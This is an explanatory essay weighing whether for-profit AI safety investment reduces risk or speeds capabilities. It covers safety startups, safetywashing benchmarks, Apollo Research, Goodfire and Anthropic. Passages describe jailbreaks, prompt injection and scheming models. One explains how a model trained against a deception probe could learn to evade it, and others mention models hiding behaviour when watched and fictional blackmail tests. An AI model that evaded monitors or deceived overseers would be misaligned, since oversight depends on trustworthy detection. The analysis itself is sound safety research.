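# Does for-profit investment in AI safety reduce risk or speed up AI capabilities?

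## What is being funded, and how can safety work be told from capabilities work?

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems, ranging from leaked customer records and hijacked chatbots to the loss of human control over machines that outperform their makers. Charities and universities have long funded research in the field. For-profit investors now fund it too, by buying stakes in companies that sell safety products and in AI developers that describe safety as their purpose. Supporters argue that this investment brings the field far more money, customers and influence than donations can. Critics argue that a company that needs revenue will drift toward capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful or more useful, and that a safety label makes this easier by reassuring recruits, customers and governments.

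"Investing in AI safety" can mean at least three things. Venture capitalists fund safety-tool companies, which sell testing, monitoring, security or insurance for AI that other firms build. Much larger sums go to safety-branded labs, which are frontier labs (developers of the most capable models) whose founders present safety as the company's purpose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the main one. Finally, some donors to safety charities also own shares in the labs whose products worry them.

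Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has done all of these. He led Anthropic's Series A round in 2021. In November 2026 his investment firm, Metaplanet, co-led a $2.2 million round for Sequent, a small London company, as Dina reported in *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe* (2026). The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* also lists him among the first backers of Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme.

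### What safety-tool companies sell

Geoff Ralston, who was president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator until 2022, founded the Safe AI Fund on the argument that safety will spread only if it is profitable. The fund initially invests $100,000 per company through a contract that later converts to shares (McKay, *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*). Ralston describes several of its holdings in *How profits can drive AI safety*. Lucid Computing provides cryptographic assurance of where in the world an AI model is running, which might interest a bank with data-location rules and conceivably a government that restricts chip exports. The AI Underwriting Company writes insurance standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, so that businesses feel confident enough to deploy them. Chimera Cybersecurity uses AI to defend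 small businesses against hackers, which is useful but doesn't make any AI system safer.

The fund's scope is even wider. In *Accelerating Safely*, Ralston invites founders working on anything related to AI safety or security. The wish list includes interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings), negotiation tools for treaties and "superhuman forecasting tools". A superhuman forecaster would be a new AI capability, even if it did a lot of good.

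Alice, an Israeli company, works at a different scale: it raised $140 million in August 2026 in a round led by Apax Digital, as Dina reported in *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship* (2026). Its chief executive put its value close to $1 billion; Israeli newspapers said $700 million to $800 million. Alice's researchers attack models before release, looking for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its safeguards) and prompt injection (instructions planted in the material a model reads that take control of it). Anthropic, Google and Cohere are among its customers. Other businesses pay to run simulated attacks on AI they already use, mostly to find data leaks and breaches of company policy.

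Many newer startups sell tools for controlling AI agents in the workplace. Dante Security raised $10 million to trace the AI agents inside a company and assign each one a human owner, according to Dina (2026), in *Dante Security exits stealth with $10M to make AI agents accountable*. A week earlier, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Vero Security had raised $11 million in seed funding to police AI agents at work, in *Vero Security raises $11M seed to police AI agents at work*. Sequent sells a more unusual product, mathematical proof that software obeys a given rule. An engineer states the rule in plain language, an AI system searches for a proof, and a separate checker containing no AI verifies every step. Its first paying customer is the cryptocurrency exchange Curve, which wanted proof that no user could take more than a set amount from depositors.

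The only total for 2026 comes from New Market Pitch, which sells market reports, so it deserves some caution. *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* counts disclosed share sales of at least $300,000 by companies whose main business is reducing harm from AI. These came to about $369 million in 2024, $626 million in 2025 and $439 million in the first five months of 2026. Adding the later rounds for Alice, Vero, Dante and Sequent brings the 2026 total to roughly $602 million by late November, though there were surely other rounds.

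Three deals made up 81.5% of the money in those five months. One was a $150 million investment in LMArena, which ranks AI models by letting users vote on their answers. It is doubtful that this is safety work, and without it the five-month total falls to $289 million. Broader definitions give larger counts. BCS's *What is AI assurance* cites a government estimate that 524 firms supply AI assurance in the United Kingdom, with 12,572 employees, while New Market Pitch found only 25 companies raising money worldwide in 2025.

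AI labs raise far more than other companies classed as AI safety. *AI Safety*, New Market Pitch's guide to the field's top startups, includes Anthropic, which by February 2026 had announced a single round of $30 billion. That is about 21 times what all the safety-tool companies in New Market Pitch's own count had raised since January 2024. Total investment in AI safety therefore differs by an order of magnitude depending on whether Anthropic is included.

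### Three questions about any investment

Economists and donors use the term "replaceability" for whether the money would have come anyway. Alice's funding round included a private equity firm, Samsung and SentinelOne, a listed security company, so adding or removing one safety-minded investor would probably have changed little. Very young companies have fewer alternatives, so a small investment from a sympathetic fund may determine whether one exists. Fortune's *February was the biggest month in venture history* (2026) reports that AI startups raised $171 billion that month, 90% of the world's venture funding, but seed funding across all industries fell about 11% from a year earlier, to $2.6 billion.

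Some research has no obvious buyer at any stage. Delaney and Guest (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, surveyed what the leading labs had published and identified three areas likely to progress slowly without outside support: models built to misbehave so that researchers can study them, risks from many AI systems interacting, and systems that are safe by design. Investors in a lab can also use replaceability as an excuse, by saying that somebody else would have bought the shares.

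**Does the work customers pay for reduce risk?** A company that buys agent tracing wants to know which employee is responsible for a misbehaving bot. Meeting that need prevents real but modest harm. Reducing larger risks depends on how well methods built for today's customers will also work on much more powerful systems. Ralston concedes that the profit motive alone is unlikely to solve the most serious dangers.

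Investment in AI safety also has indirect effects. Safety products make AI easier to sell. According to BCS, the British government expects assurance to reduce risk and speed adoption, and Ralston considers wider adoption a welcome side effect. Someone who thinks AI is already being deployed too fast would consider it a harm. An investment can also add a competitor, give a lab a reputation for being safer, or produce profits for charity. For example, Seldon Labs, which runs an accelerator for AI security startups, raised money through the charitable platform Manifund under terms that return any gains to the funder's Manifund balance.

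*What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, shows how little agreement there is on these questions. It began with a post from Coordinal Research, a group that works on automating safety research and was unsure whether to become a company. The post lists objections that founders hear: building tests for dangerous abilities does the labs' work for them ("You'll just safety-wash labs along the way"), work on jailbreaks misses the core problem, and automated research is capabilities work under another name. The post adds that markets large enough to support important safety work are hard to find outside cybersecurity and testing.

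Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that almost all startups are good for the world, and that the harmful few bet on building very powerful general AI or on speeding up AI research. But Habryka thought that people in the safety community are unusually drawn to those businesses, because they saw the technology coming before other investors did. When others objected that this dodged the question, Habryka agreed that avoiding harm and being substantially good for safety are separate tests.

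Another participant wrote that every company founded by safety-conscious people had done net harm, then narrowed the claim to general-purpose frontier labs. Someone else rated the interpretability company Goodfire and the security company Gray Swan as positive and Anthropic as debatable. One participant suggested that a startup could sell an option to buy it for $1 billion, so that growth beyond that point would no longer reward its owners. A sceptic pointed to OpenAI's cap on investors' profits, which had not worked, and the proposer replied that a cap of 100 times the stake encourages investors to aim well past it. Nobody in the thread offered measurements to support these judgements.

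### Safetywashing, and an attempt to measure it

The charge of "safety-washing" can mean that researchers present work that mainly makes models more capable as progress on safety, or that a company uses the word "safety" to make an ordinary commercial business look better. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made the first systematic attempt to measure the research kind. They traced it to three habits: people treat whatever a safety team publishes as safety work, companies report flattering scores for public relations, and researchers describe their projects in terms that appeal to grantmakers.

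Their idea was to check whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, measure anything beyond general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. After putting the benchmarks on a common scale, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. If *B* is the table of scores, with a row for each model, and *PC₁* is that set of weights, then:

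Capabilities score of model *i* = (*B* · *PC₁*)ᵢ

This capabilities score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, with higher meaning safer, and computed the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark near that level is hard to distinguish from another capability test.

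| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising superhuman AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 62.1% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 28.5% |
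| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. A developer could raise its ETHICS or TruthfulQA score by training a bigger model and announce the result as a safety gain. Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had done something similar. It cited as a safety metric a section of a bias test that the test's designers had included only to check question-answering. One of the two largest "AI safety" rounds in New Market Pitch's 2026 count went to LMArena, whose main measure, the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, mostly reflects capability.

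People read too much into these correlations. As Ren and colleagues say, a low correlation doesn't show that a test is good, since a test that returned random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. A property with a high correlation can still be important, but the correlation suggests that the problem will probably ease as models improve, so money spent on it is more wasteful than harmful. Correlations across models can also mislead about a technique applied to one model. The Brier score, which grades a model's stated confidence against its results, correlated at 95.5% with accuracy because it mixes calibration with how often the model is right. A purer calibration measure correlated at 20.1%. Yet the Brier score can still be useful for comparing two calibration methods on the same model.

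The bigger gap for an investor is that Ren and colleagues left out interpretability, Goodfire's field, because it lacked established benchmarks. They also evaluated benchmarks rather than products, and a product that does well on a benchmark uncorrelated with capabilities may still speed up deployment.

*PropensityBench* (2025) tested whether models would use dangerous capabilities when given the option. It found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safe conduct and LMArena score, its measure of general ability. This fits a distinction Ren and colleagues had tentatively drawn between a model's knowledge of good behaviour and how it tends to behave.

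Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with other tests of the same thing. For example, one item in a popular bias test mentions that Maria and John go to the gym, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A model may pick John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on the test correlated more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. This test is often the only bias result that developers publish with a new commercial model.

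Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that whether a safety benchmark tracks capability can depend on how it is scored. On R-Judge, which asks a model to spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents at work, the official score correlated at 0.76 with a standard knowledge test, but a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on that score. The share of harmless records that a model correctly labelled safe correlated with the knowledge test at only 0.16, down from 0.85 when the team had tested just nine models. The choice of models may matter in larger samples too. The correlation between capability and refraining from blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across 40, though the difference is within the margin of error. Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models, so the broad split in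 their table is more reliable than any single number in it.

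## Do companies that sell safety tools make AI safer, or drift toward capabilities?

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme, meaning that they pursue their own goals while appearing to cooperate. In January 2026 Apollo left the organisation that had housed it as a nonprofit project and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Hobbhahn (2026) explained the change in *The case for AGI safety products*, which is probably the most careful argument for selling safety tools, partly because he spells out when the argument would fail.

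### Hobbhahn's four arguments

Hobbhahn defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can competently run research projects that would take a human expert six months or longer. An "AGI safety product" has to reduce the risk from such systems and make money. Hobbhahn's candidates include monitors for AI agents, software for running evaluations, interpretability tools and automated attacks on models.

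The first argument is that customers already want some of what would make AGI safer. This depends on tools built for today's systems also working on much more powerful ones. Hobbhahn expects the AI that automates research to descend from today's models, so evaluation and monitoring software would need to be adapted, not replaced. Even if models stop reasoning in readable English, agents built on them will probably still act through code and other channels people can read.

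Methods developed for common failures also have to work on catastrophic ones. Controls that keep a malicious employee away from sensitive files would obstruct a misaligned model too, and a team that can build a well-calibrated monitor for leaked data can adapt it to look for sabotage. Teams can also learn from common failures because they happen often.

If AI does more of the economy's work, the people overseeing it will need tools. Hobbhahn notes that IT security is worth about 5–10% of the IT market and thinks AI safety could reach a similar share. Because companies and governments lead most fields and nonprofits rarely do, Hobbhahn wants people who worry about extreme risks to run the leading safety companies.

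The third argument is about computing power. Hobbhahn thinks an organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027, and guesses that venture capitalists will provide that money faster than charities will.

Finally, Hobbhahn argues that this can't be left to ordinary entrepreneurs. They would arrive years late, lack expertise, and build for failures that had already happened, but some AI failures have to be prevented the first time.

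The arguments about market size and computing power show only that safety companies could become large. Whether that would be good depends on the first argument. Hobbhahn acknowledges this, calling these products a good idea "if and only if" the incentives to sell them align with safety. Otherwise they are "an actively bad idea", since the company gets pulled toward less useful work. Anyone who thinks safety depends mainly on theoretical breakthroughs should reject the whole case. Hobbhahn would leave most theory and governance work to nonprofits.

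The first and last arguments are in slight tension. If customers reliably rewarded safety, it would hardly matter who ran the company. Hobbhahn's case works only if demand matches safety well enough to pay the staff, but not so well that a purely commercial firm would do the same job. That could easily be true of a young market, but it is less obvious that it would stay true once large security companies moved in.

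Ralston cites aviation and cybersecurity as precedents. Billions of people fly without worrying because decades of work made flying safe, and cybersecurity is a $300 billion industry that helps the internet economy grow. Cybersecurity is the better comparison for agent monitoring because attacks are frequent and customers can see what they are paying to stop. Aviation also learned a great deal from crashes. Neither precedent is a good guide to failures that nobody notices until it is too late.

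Other advocates put more weight on what companies learn and on the founders and funders they produce. They argue that revenue shows someone values the work, and that a successful company trains people who can found the next one and makes some of them rich enough to fund it. One commenter on Hobbhahn's essay calls the underlying idea a "negative alignment tax": if making a system controllable also makes it more valuable, developers will pay for control without being told to. This applies only to the part of safety that makes a product work better.

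### Good feedback on the wrong question

Customers mostly reward a vendor for fixing their immediate problems. Critics of for-profit safety work say this pushes a company to work quickly on problems that may have little to do with extreme risk.

The usual reply is that nonprofits get hardly any feedback. A charity can spend years on a test for dangerous behaviour that no lab adopts, supported by funders who see an annual report. This complaint is fair, especially for evaluations and monitoring, where tools protect people only if they are used. But sales measure only how useful a tool is to its buyer. Grantmakers at least try to judge its effect on the world, though they may judge badly.

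Nonprofits have distorted incentives too. They chase grants, prestigious publications and the approval of other researchers, and they depend on far fewer funders than a startup does. But a misguided nonprofit usually just wastes money, while a company can grow rich and hire hundreds of people to do something harmful. This pattern has exceptions, since OpenAI began as a nonprofit.

Critics also say that safety companies have a bad record, usually with Anthropic in mind. Defenders reply that the known cases are too few to establish a pattern. Some add that capabilities work receives roughly 250 times as much money as safety work, so the field would lose a lot by avoiding every risky venture. That ratio suggests that a safety startup which accidentally helps capabilities will add little to total capabilities work, but also that the field has few researchers to spare for companies that drift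 toward capabilities.

### Does unreliable AI act as a brake?

A more uncomfortable objection is that safety tools can speed up capabilities even when they work. Mistakes and data leaks slow the adoption of AI, so a monitor that prevents them gives developers more income to train the next model. A commenter who was considering building monitors raised this with Hobbhahn and suggested asking whether the capabilities team at a company that cares about safety only for profit could have built the same tool.

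Apollo's side replied that good monitors probably do make AI more useful to businesses, but are unlikely to advance the most capable models, which hundreds of people at the labs already work on full time. The commenter answered that monitors would still make training those models more profitable and the AI boom less likely to be a bubble.

Apollo's reply is stronger on technical progress than on money. Still, one vendor's effect on the labs' income is likely to be tiny, and the race has other causes, including national security and investor demand. The objection also applies to nonprofits, since a charity that publishes a monitor removes the same brake, possibly faster because the monitor is free.

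A related argument, which gained force in 2026, is that a lab's safety spending settles at an equilibrium, where another dollar would no longer pay for itself by preventing scandals, lost customers or regulation. If the lab wants ten units of monitoring and outsiders supply three for free, it may make only seven itself, leaving the total unchanged. On this view, outside work helps when it covers things the lab would never have paid for, such as ambitious research with no commercial use or methods for verifying treaties.

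The argument is weaker for companies than for grant-funded work that labs can use for free. A vendor that charges for its monitor isn't giving the lab a free substitute, and a better or cheaper product can persuade a lab to buy more monitoring than before.

The second part of the argument is that small accidents serve as warnings. Visible accidents frighten governments and the public, so preventing small ones could delay the rules that would prevent large ones. This is hard to act on, because few people would want a hospital's AI agent to leak records for the sake of better legislation, and an accident that seems small at first can turn out to be serious.

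Some evidence suggests that accidents make AI labs more willing to pay to find out why their models behave as they do. The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* that after OpenAI's AI caused security breaches inside and outside the company in the summer of 2026, its leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire.

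### How drift happens, and what Apollo has sold

Hobbhahn calls drift "getting pulled sideways" and gives an example close to his own work. A firm starts by selling safety evaluations to labs. The labs like its work and ask for capability evaluations too. Then they ask for training environments, which are simulated tasks that a model practises on, earning a reward when it succeeds. Both later products make more money than the safety evaluations.

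A firm can move from selling evaluations to selling training environments in small steps because the two products are so alike. An evaluation needs a task, a setting in which the model attempts it, and a program that grades the attempt. If the lab uses the grade as a reward in training, the evaluation becomes a training environment. The same engineers can build both for the same customer, but a firm that sells training environments is directly making models more capable.

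A company can also find a respectable justification for each step toward capabilities. Hobbhahn lists a few: capability work might pay for more safety work, or building monitors for ordinary failures might teach the team to build better safety monitors. These justifications can be true, which makes the motivated reasoning hard to catch. One commenter recommended a similar path, saying that founders should change direction until something sells and return to safety later with more money and a bigger team. That is sensible startup advice, but it assumes that the investors and staff who joined for the profitable product will agree to go back to safety work.

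Apollo's record since January is still short. In *Apollo Research is becoming a PBC*, Apollo Research (2026) said that the venture firm 50Y had led its first investment round and that Ralston's fund had also invested. Investors offered more money than Apollo took, so Apollo could probably have replaced any one of them. Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo took the seat. The announcement doesn't mention a veto, and without one the other two directors can outvote him.

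Apollo's main product is Watcher, which monitors AI agents that write software. When Apollo launched it in February, it told companies that they faced a trade-off between productivity and safety, and that Watcher would resolve it (*Apollo x Tailscale*, 2026). Apollo later made a version free, and *Watcher is now self-serve* promises that developers will "continue to move fast" while the tool blocks dangerous actions, such as leaking a password or publishing private code. By December, Apollo described Watcher on its home page, *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, as monitoring trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) a month for fast-growing startups and multinational companies, a figure that measures use rather than sales.

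Selling to ordinary businesses resembles another of Hobbhahn's examples, in which a firm finds that labs are too small a market and moves to corporate customers without a clear argument that its work will still carry over to labs. Apollo does argue that its work will carry over. According to *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), its product team gathers feedback from real use, its research team improves the monitors, and Apollo publishes what it learns so that labs can improve theirs.

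In *AI Agent Monitoring*, Apollo reports that it attacked the system Anthropic uses to approve or block its coding agents' actions, then did the same for OpenAI in September. It found weaknesses in OpenAI's system and is helping to fix them. This is decent evidence that skill in monitoring today's agents is useful inside a frontier lab, but it isn't yet evidence about much more capable agents.

On that point, Apollo's researchers are more pessimistic than its marketing. The May update says that future models will probably be much harder to align than current ones, and that detection will get harder as models become more aware of being watched. It also made evaluations of today's models a second priority, because they can't show what the next generation will do. The same doubt applies to monitors for today's agents. In January, Hobbhahn had admitted that the case for safety monitoring, the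 most promising product, was unproven in practice.

Nothing Apollo has announced suggests that it sells capability evaluations or training environments. It has continued to work for labs. Between February and July, it assessed four OpenAI models and one from Meta, according to its list of evaluations in *A Science of Scheming*. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month assignment inside OpenAI, which six Apollo staff began in November to check whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them.

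Apollo had a conflict of interest before it changed its legal form, because it charged companies it evaluated. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), published two months before the change, said that Apollo generally asked those companies for a market-rate fee. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the result, and it refuses investments from companies it evaluates. A nonprofit evaluator that charges fees needs the same rules.

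### Goodfire and the detector problem

Goodfire is a harder case because its product extends to training. The company raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation in early 2026, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, and chief scientist, Tom McGrath. Around the same time, McGrath set out a plan called "intentional design" in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*.

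Developers usually train a model, test it, change the training data and try again. McGrath wants to see what each piece of data is about to teach the model and then choose which lessons it keeps. In the essay's example, a model trains on arithmetic answers written in pirate slang. It gets better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate. To separate the lessons, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into directions that researchers can label with concepts. It then scores each concept:

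Score of concept *f* = average over tokens *t* of *a*(*f*, *t*) × [*d*(*f*) · *g*(*t*)]

Here *a*(*f*, *t*) is how active the concept is at a given token, and *d*(*f*) is its direction inside the model. The gradient, *g*(*t*), is how the training error would change if the model's internal state changed at that token. A large score, positive or negative, means that the example strongly affects that concept. Someone could then keep "arithmetic" and discard "pirate". Deleting the pirate direction fails because the model learns the same thing another way, but McGrath says that other algorithms work for fairly simple behaviours. Eventually an AI system with a written set of principles could make this choice for every example.

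Many safety researchers dislike this idea. Suppose developers build a probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity and flags deception, and then penalise the model whenever the probe fires. The model might become honest, or it might learn to deceive in a way the probe misses. The probe would then no longer detect the deception, but its clean readings would reassure the developers. Choosing among labelled concepts doesn't obviously avoid this problem, since whatever the labels miss can still change.

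Goodfire accepts that crude versions fail in this way, but cites an experiment on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Its researchers rewarded a model for avoiding statements that a probe flagged, but ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model. Training couldn't alter the copy, so changes to the trained model's internals alone couldn't hide hallucinations from the probe. The method reduced hallucinations and kept working over billions of tokens of training. To the team's surprise, the probe still worked on the trained model too.

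That is evidence against the claim that training on a detector always ruins the detector. But hallucinations are an easier case, because researchers can check a model's statements against the facts to see whether the probe is missing any. They have no comparable way to check for hidden intentions, where a detector's mistakes would do the most damage.

McGrath also proposes using one set of interpretability tools for training and reserving a different set for the final check. McGrath concedes that this is hypothetical, and that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models store concepts, so a model that learned to evade one might evade others. Balsam and McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that the techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet.

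Intentional design could speed up capabilities even if the detectors keep working. McGrath says its two main benefits are alignment and models that learn more from each example. McGrath expects "a dramatically better return to scale", which means a more capable model for the same computing power. McGrath also says that Goodfire isn't trying to build a general superintelligence or AI that improves itself. That may well be sincere, but a lab that bought the method could use it to build either.

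It is less clear how much of this Goodfire sells. Critics have inferred from its marketing and from second-hand accounts that training with interpretability is central to its pitch to customers. Others say the customer work they have seen was different, and regard intentional design as a research bet. The best-documented contract is with OpenAI, which brought in Goodfire in November 2026 alongside Apollo and two other assessors. OpenAI said the purpose was "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Debugging a training run is useful for making a model either safer or more capable.

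OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, at least four times its valuation early in the year. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. This is some evidence against the suspicion that the founders only want to cash out, though they would also have refused if they expected a higher price later.

Apollo and Goodfire work with OpenAI on different terms, which helps show whom each company serves. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unflattering. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz welcomed the extra help on interpretability but thought Goodfire's arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

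## Did Anthropic start a race to the top, or add a competitor to the race?

Unlike Apollo and Goodfire, which work for frontier labs, Anthropic is a frontier lab itself, so nobody disputes that it does capabilities work. Its supporters claim that this is outweighed by the safety gains from its own research and from rivals copying its better practices. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

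### The argument, and the evidence it needs

In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic argued that safety researchers need frontier models to study, because the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods work only on large models. These models are so expensive that a lab building them has to sell something. In a pitch to investors that leaked in April 2023, Anthropic estimated that its next model would cost $1 billion over 18 months.

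Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a successful and careful lab can start a "race to the top", in which rivals adopt its published safety methods and match its practices to compete for staff. For example, when recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

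To support the first step, Anthropic would need safety discoveries that outsiders couldn't have made on smaller or publicly available models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei said that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, access to frontier models taught Anthropic less about the worst dangers in its first years than *Core Views* had implied, and most of the benefit has come recently.

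Few people dispute that developing frontier models takes revenue, but it is less clear how much a company's influence depends on being in front. Amodei says that a leading company does more to raise other companies' standards, but also that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and that the race to the top still works to some extent from further back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic is drawing rivals into two races, one toward safer practices and one toward superintelligence, and could run the safety race from second place. An investor who helps Anthropic move from second to first therefore gives it some extra influence but also speeds up the field somewhat, and nobody has measured the size of either effect.

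The last step needs evidence that rivals changed because of Anthropic. Amodei's recruiting story is first-hand but hard to check. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but cautions that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care.

### Who copied the scaling policy

The best-documented case is the scaling policy, a set of rules that ties a lab's safeguards to what its models can do. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and other labs followed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's policy defined levels of capability and the protections each would require, and the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put those protections in place in time.

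| Date | Lab and policy | Other pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Britain was asking labs for safety policies before its November summit |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | The summit had taken place a month earlier |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | The Seoul AI summit began four days later |
| February 2025 | Meta, Frontier AI Framework; xAI, a draft policy | Both had pledged at Seoul to publish one by then |

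The timing suggests that Anthropic influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though both were also dealing with governments that wanted safety frameworks. The nonprofit now called METR had also helped develop the idea. The Seoul pledge is enough to explain Meta's and xAI's frameworks. But the governments at Seoul were asking for something labs had already shown they could produce, and GovAI says these frameworks later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic probably influenced other labs through governments at least as much as through competition for staff and customers.

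Rivals were also copying the easy step of writing a policy. A company that keeps a promise to stop training could lose its place in the market. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

A more recent example is stronger in some ways. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, whether or not other labs did the same. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to his wider proposal. OpenAI's arrangements with Apollo and Goodfire followed quickly, in November, but the summer's security breaches had given OpenAI its own reasons to act, and a White House accord had called for similar steps.

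### What Anthropic has given up

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out that November and took the lead in the market. This is probably the clearest case of Anthropic losing a commercial advantage by holding back. Anthropic also publishes safety research that competitors can use for free, although safety research can help sell AI too. For example, before founding Anthropic, Amodei and several colleagues worked on training models from human feedback, which made language models better behaved and much easier to turn into products.

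Amodei has taken policy positions that many technology companies oppose. He publicly fought a 2025 attempt to stop American states from regulating AI, and by June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wanted rules that went beyond transparency. In November he wrote that a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. These positions could cost Anthropic money, but they would also cost its rivals money, so they are less of a sacrifice than holding back a product when rivals don't.

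Anthropic's record on actual bills is more mixed. In 2024 it asked California's legislature to weaken SB 1047, a safety bill, by removing the state's power to penalise careless developers before a disaster happened. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, and that its own policy had proved ambiguous when first applied to a product. Legislators made most of the changes it wanted. Anthropic then sent the governor a mildly favourable letter but didn't formally support the bill, which he vetoed. A year later it endorsed SB 53, a lighter law.

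Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz concludes that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it and sometimes doesn't, which fits this record better.

### The case that it sped things up

Some critics start with what Anthropic's founders did at OpenAI. Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and in 2020 several of the future founders published "scaling laws" showing that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on 10,000 chips at once, while some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. These critics call the founders "moderate accelerationists" and say they kept finding safety reasons to build faster.

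The founders' circle scaled up models because they expected others to do so soon anyway, hoped that a lead would give them time to make the models safe, and worried that waiting would let computing power build up and cause a sudden jump later. Critics reply that Google didn't commit to scaling until ChatGPT alarmed it, so it was far from certain that anyone else would have scaled up at the same time. This is a fair challenge to the founders' judgement, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of founding Anthropic, because GPT-3 already existed when they left OpenAI, and OpenAI would have carried on without them.

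Anthropic's own products are more relevant. *Core Views* said that the company generally didn't publish capabilities research because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". At least two early investors believed after talking with Amodei that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier. In July 2023 it released a model that could read 100,000 tokens at a time, about three times ChatGPT's limit. By Anthropic's description, Claude 3 Opus advanced the frontier in March 2024, and that October the company was early to sell an agent that could operate a computer. Some employees have since said that staying behind was a general aim and never a policy. In September 2026, Karpf wrote that Anthropic was winning the race it was warning about, with two profitable quarters in a row and a claimed potential market of $30 trillion.

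Critics also say that outsiders have no good way to hold Anthropic's leaders to their word. Until July 2024, some departing employees signed agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that they had signed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied that Anthropic was removing these terms, wouldn't enforce the old ones, and regretted that some had been unclear. Neel Nanda, who had signed one of the agreements, said it explicitly banned disclosure. The same critics point out that Anthropic promised in its 2023 scaling policy to arrange its finances so that it could afford a pause. Later versions left this promise out, and Anthropic didn't list the change.

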